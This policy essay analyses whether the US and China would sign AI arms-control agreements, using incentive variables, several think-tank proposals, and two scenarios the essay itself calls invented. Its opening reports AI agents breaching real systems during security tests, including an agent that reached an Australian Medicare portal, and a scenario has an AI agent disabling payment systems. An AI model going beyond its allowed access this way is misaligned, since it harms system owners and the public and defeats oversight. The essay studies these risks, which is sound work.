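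AI agents have also got into computer systems without anyone intending an attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age.

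Such incidents embarrass a company and its own government before they affect anyone else. Both governments could still come to fear them, because neither gains when an agent ignores its instructions. But the Australian delay suggests that the new US–China incident channel could be too slow. If a company takes months to tell an ally, Washington may have nothing to pass on to Beijing in time.

### Fear of losing and the threat of sabotage

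In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish the dangers that a rival wins an AI race, that the race starts a war, and that people lose control of AI far more capable than they are.

Fear of defeat or war raises *d*, but it usually raises *c* or *s* as well. Fear of losing control lowers *c*, since beating a rival is worth little if the winner cannot control what it has built. This fear is therefore the most likely to move the country that is ahead. Trump has shown little sign of it. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

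AI capability is harder to measure than a stock of planes or missiles, so both governments may believe they are winning, and then neither feels much pressure to accept limits. A sudden breakthrough would correct that mistake, but the country that achieved it would then have more to lose by stopping.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain both sides. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. If one country came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival could corrupt the training run through a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Because governments would expect this, none would try to build such an AI. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks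 and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into them.

If the threat is credible, it lowers *c*, because a government gives up little by promising not to attempt something its rival would wreck. An agreement would then put in writing a restraint that already existed.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that deterrence through threats of sabotage would be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. A state might also protect its project too well for sabotage to do enough damage. They add that nuclear history suggests someone always misses a deterrent threat, which risks accidental escalation. They accept that deterrence could buy time for safety research, and that an unrestrained race also risks escalation.

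The threat would also raise *s*, as happened in Iran after the bombing of its nuclear sites, because a register of chips would double as a list of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The officials decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Attacking a Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous because China now has nuclear weapons.

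### Maximum pressure or modest cooperation

McGuire would combine talks on a few safety questions with much tighter export controls. He argues that Beijing cares more about catching up than about the misuse of AI, and that it regards limits on AI as a form of arms control, which its military writers describe as a "struggle" in which strong countries protect their advantages. Some of them say that arms concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet decline. His plan has four steps:

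1. Washington closes the loopholes that let China buy, rent, smuggle or make advanced chips.
2. The American lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24.
3. Beijing comes to see American AI as a grave threat, and accepts limits on its own models in return for modest limits on American ones.
4. It keeps its word, because better American models would help to catch it cheating.

Both governments have to sign, and a wider American lead could move them in opposite directions. In the first section's invented numbers, each side begins with *b* + *d* at 6 and *c* + *s* at 11. A wider lead might raise China's *b* + *d* to 12, enough for it to sign. But the same lead would make refusal less painful for the United States, lowering its *d* from 4 to 2, and make its advantage more valuable, raising its *c* from 6 to 8. Its *b* + *d* would then be 4 and its *c* + *s* 13. McGuire would presumably answer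 that the leader gives up little by accepting modest limits. The INF Treaty partly supports this view, since the United States gave up its Pershing missiles and admitted Soviet inspectors while its rival was in decline.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander reply to McGuire. They propose regular meetings between experts from both governments instead of a negotiation. The experts would compare how they test models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. They model this on the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated the timing of that announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy.

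The two proposals rest partly on different readings of one meeting. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire treats this as evidence of bad faith. MacCarthy and Schonander call it a mismatch that both governments could avoid by sending senior officials together with experts. One meeting cannot show which reading is right, but MacCarthy and Schonander's is easier to test.

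An exchange of this kind adds almost nothing to *c* or *s*, so governments need little pressure to agree to it. It also creates no binding commitments. Its value would come later, if engineers who already knew each other had to design a monitoring device or explain an incident at short notice.

Neither proposal offers China defensive help with its power grids and telephone networks, an inducement that could matter a great deal to Beijing and would raise China's *b*. Anthropic gave about 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could repair their software. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the order on Fable but still limits the latest Mythos model to approved American users.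 MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to cover such help, and they quote Triolo's judgment that giving China access is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

### Whether to wait for a crisis

Leicht thinks most people planning AI treaties focus on the wrong problem, finding terms that would satisfy everyone. In his view, no large AI power has a real incentive to offer terms that the others could accept. If Washington wanted to restrain American developers, it could do so by law without other countries' agreement. Verification would expose confidential models and the extent of China's chip smuggling. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject, and it almost failed once heads of government noticed that the economy was at stake. A treaty that took years to negotiate would face several such reversals.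 He therefore expects leaders to strike narrow deals during emergencies.

Leicht's argument about American law works only for dangers that begin in the United States. Congress cannot regulate a model that a Chinese company trains in China, or the copies of it that criminals use. His favourite precedent, the 2015 Iran deal, also took much longer than an emergency summit. Secret talks began in 2012, and the negotiators could rely on an inspection agency that had existed for more than half a century.

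In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) also expect binding rules to come only after a crisis. They want governments to draft agreements now that settle the main obligations, rely on existing institutions for enforcement, and have separable parts that officials can match to the crisis. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments agreed.

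Their comparison of past crises is more useful than a list of successes, because it includes a failure.

| Crisis | What it had | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking crisis, 2007–08 | Similar harm to all major economies, causes that experts understood, strong central banks | New international rules on bank capital |
| WannaCry, 2017, malicious software that infected over 200,000 computers in a day | A clear technical cause and a trusted national agency | Reforms in Britain, very little internationally |
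| Covid-19 | Enormous harm, but a disputed origin and a weak World Health Organization | No strong system for the next pandemic |

A crisis over AI could easily resemble the pandemic. The origins of the current cyberattacks are already disputed, and no international body has the authority over AI that central banks have over banks. Chatham House itself judges that China cannot accept outside access to its models and training processes.

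The Kigali example supports drafting but not waiting for a disaster, since governments agreed on it without a sudden one. Nuclear arms control also qualifies the argument. McGuire, who also does not want to wait for a catastrophe, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. But that treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors, and Soviet leaders did not accept inspectors until 1986.

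Officials can draft a treaty and keep it ready for a crisis, but they can't use network taps or trusted data centres that nobody has built. A government that waits for proof of danger may also find, as Merkel did in the 2010 Greek debt crisis, that the events that provide it have made the remedy more expensive without convincing voters.

### Inspectors at home

Pressure could also come from American voters and lawmakers. Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before Congress on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators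 inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A law like this would make a foreign agreement easier to accept. Companies would already be keeping records and submitting to tests, so an international duty to do the same would add little to *c*. They would also want their Chinese competitors to carry the same burden, much as West Germany wanted American nuclear plants to, which would raise *b*, the inducement. And Beijing would have more reason to trust an American promise backed by a statute than one backed by the president's word.

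The effect on *s* is less certain. Admitting an American evaluator with a security clearance is different from admitting a Chinese inspector who reports to Beijing. Domestic inspection would still give companies practice in showing inspectors only what they need to see. Each country could then check a sample of the other's inspections, much as the IAEA agreed to verify Euratom's work without repeating all of it. But a new office whose staff know every laboratory's secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

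Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it and Trump signed it in March 2027, evaluators would not arrive before the autumn of 2028. The voluntary scheme the White House announced on 3 December moves faster. Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

### Two paths

The two stories below are invented. In both, the agreement under discussion is a monitored limit on large training runs, and for simplicity the two governments have the same numbers.

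| Time | *b* + *d* | *c* + *s* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preparation first** | | | |
| 2027, before any change | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 + 5 = 11 | refuse |
| 2029, monitoring ready | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | refuse |
| 2029, after a shared shock | 2 + 7 = 9 | 5 + 2 = 7 | sign |
| **Crisis first** | | | |
| 2027, during the crisis | 2 + 8 = 10 | 6 + 6 = 12 | issue statements |
| 2030, monitoring ready | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 | refuse |

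In 2027 engineers from both countries compare ways to test models, then try out a network tap on each other's equipment. Neither government has promised anything, so the work is easy to approve. Congress passes a law on domestic inspection, and Chinese regulators tighten their own rules. By early 2029 both countries have a register of large data centres, working taps and a jointly built facility for rerunning samples of computing work. Officials have drafted a treaty, but their leaders see no need for it.

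That spring, an AI agent disables payment systems in both countries within the same week. Investigators on both sides trace it to software that anyone could download, so neither government can sensibly blame the other. The shock is smaller than the crisis in the other story, but the leaders sign because most of the drawbacks of signing have already gone.

A year later the fear has faded and *d* is back to 4. Staying in the agreement is worth 2 − 5 − 2 = −5, and leaving is worth −4 − *x*, so the exit cost *x* has to be at least 1. The negotiators had planned for this by having the United States release licences for advanced chips, and China licences for rare earths, every six months. Each can withhold the next batch if the other stops reporting.

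In one scenario, a crisis comes first. In the summer of 2027, an AI-assisted attack shuts down part of the American power grid for several days. The attackers used an open Chinese model, and some members of Congress accuse Beijing of helping them. Chinese officials say that an American tool found the weakness the attackers exploited. The two presidents speak within hours over the incident channel and meet the following month, both wanting to be seen to act.

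The presidents' advisers propose a limit on training runs. No device can yet confirm such a limit without exposing secrets, so each country's inspectors would have to read code in the other's data centres. After weeks of accusations, neither security service will allow that. The presidents condemn attacks on civilian infrastructure, promise to notify each other sooner and ask a working group, which meets twice, to study verification.

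Power companies repair the weakness the attackers used, and newspapers move on to other subjects. Engineers finish the monitoring devices in 2030, but by then *d* is back to 4 and neither government has enough reason to install them.
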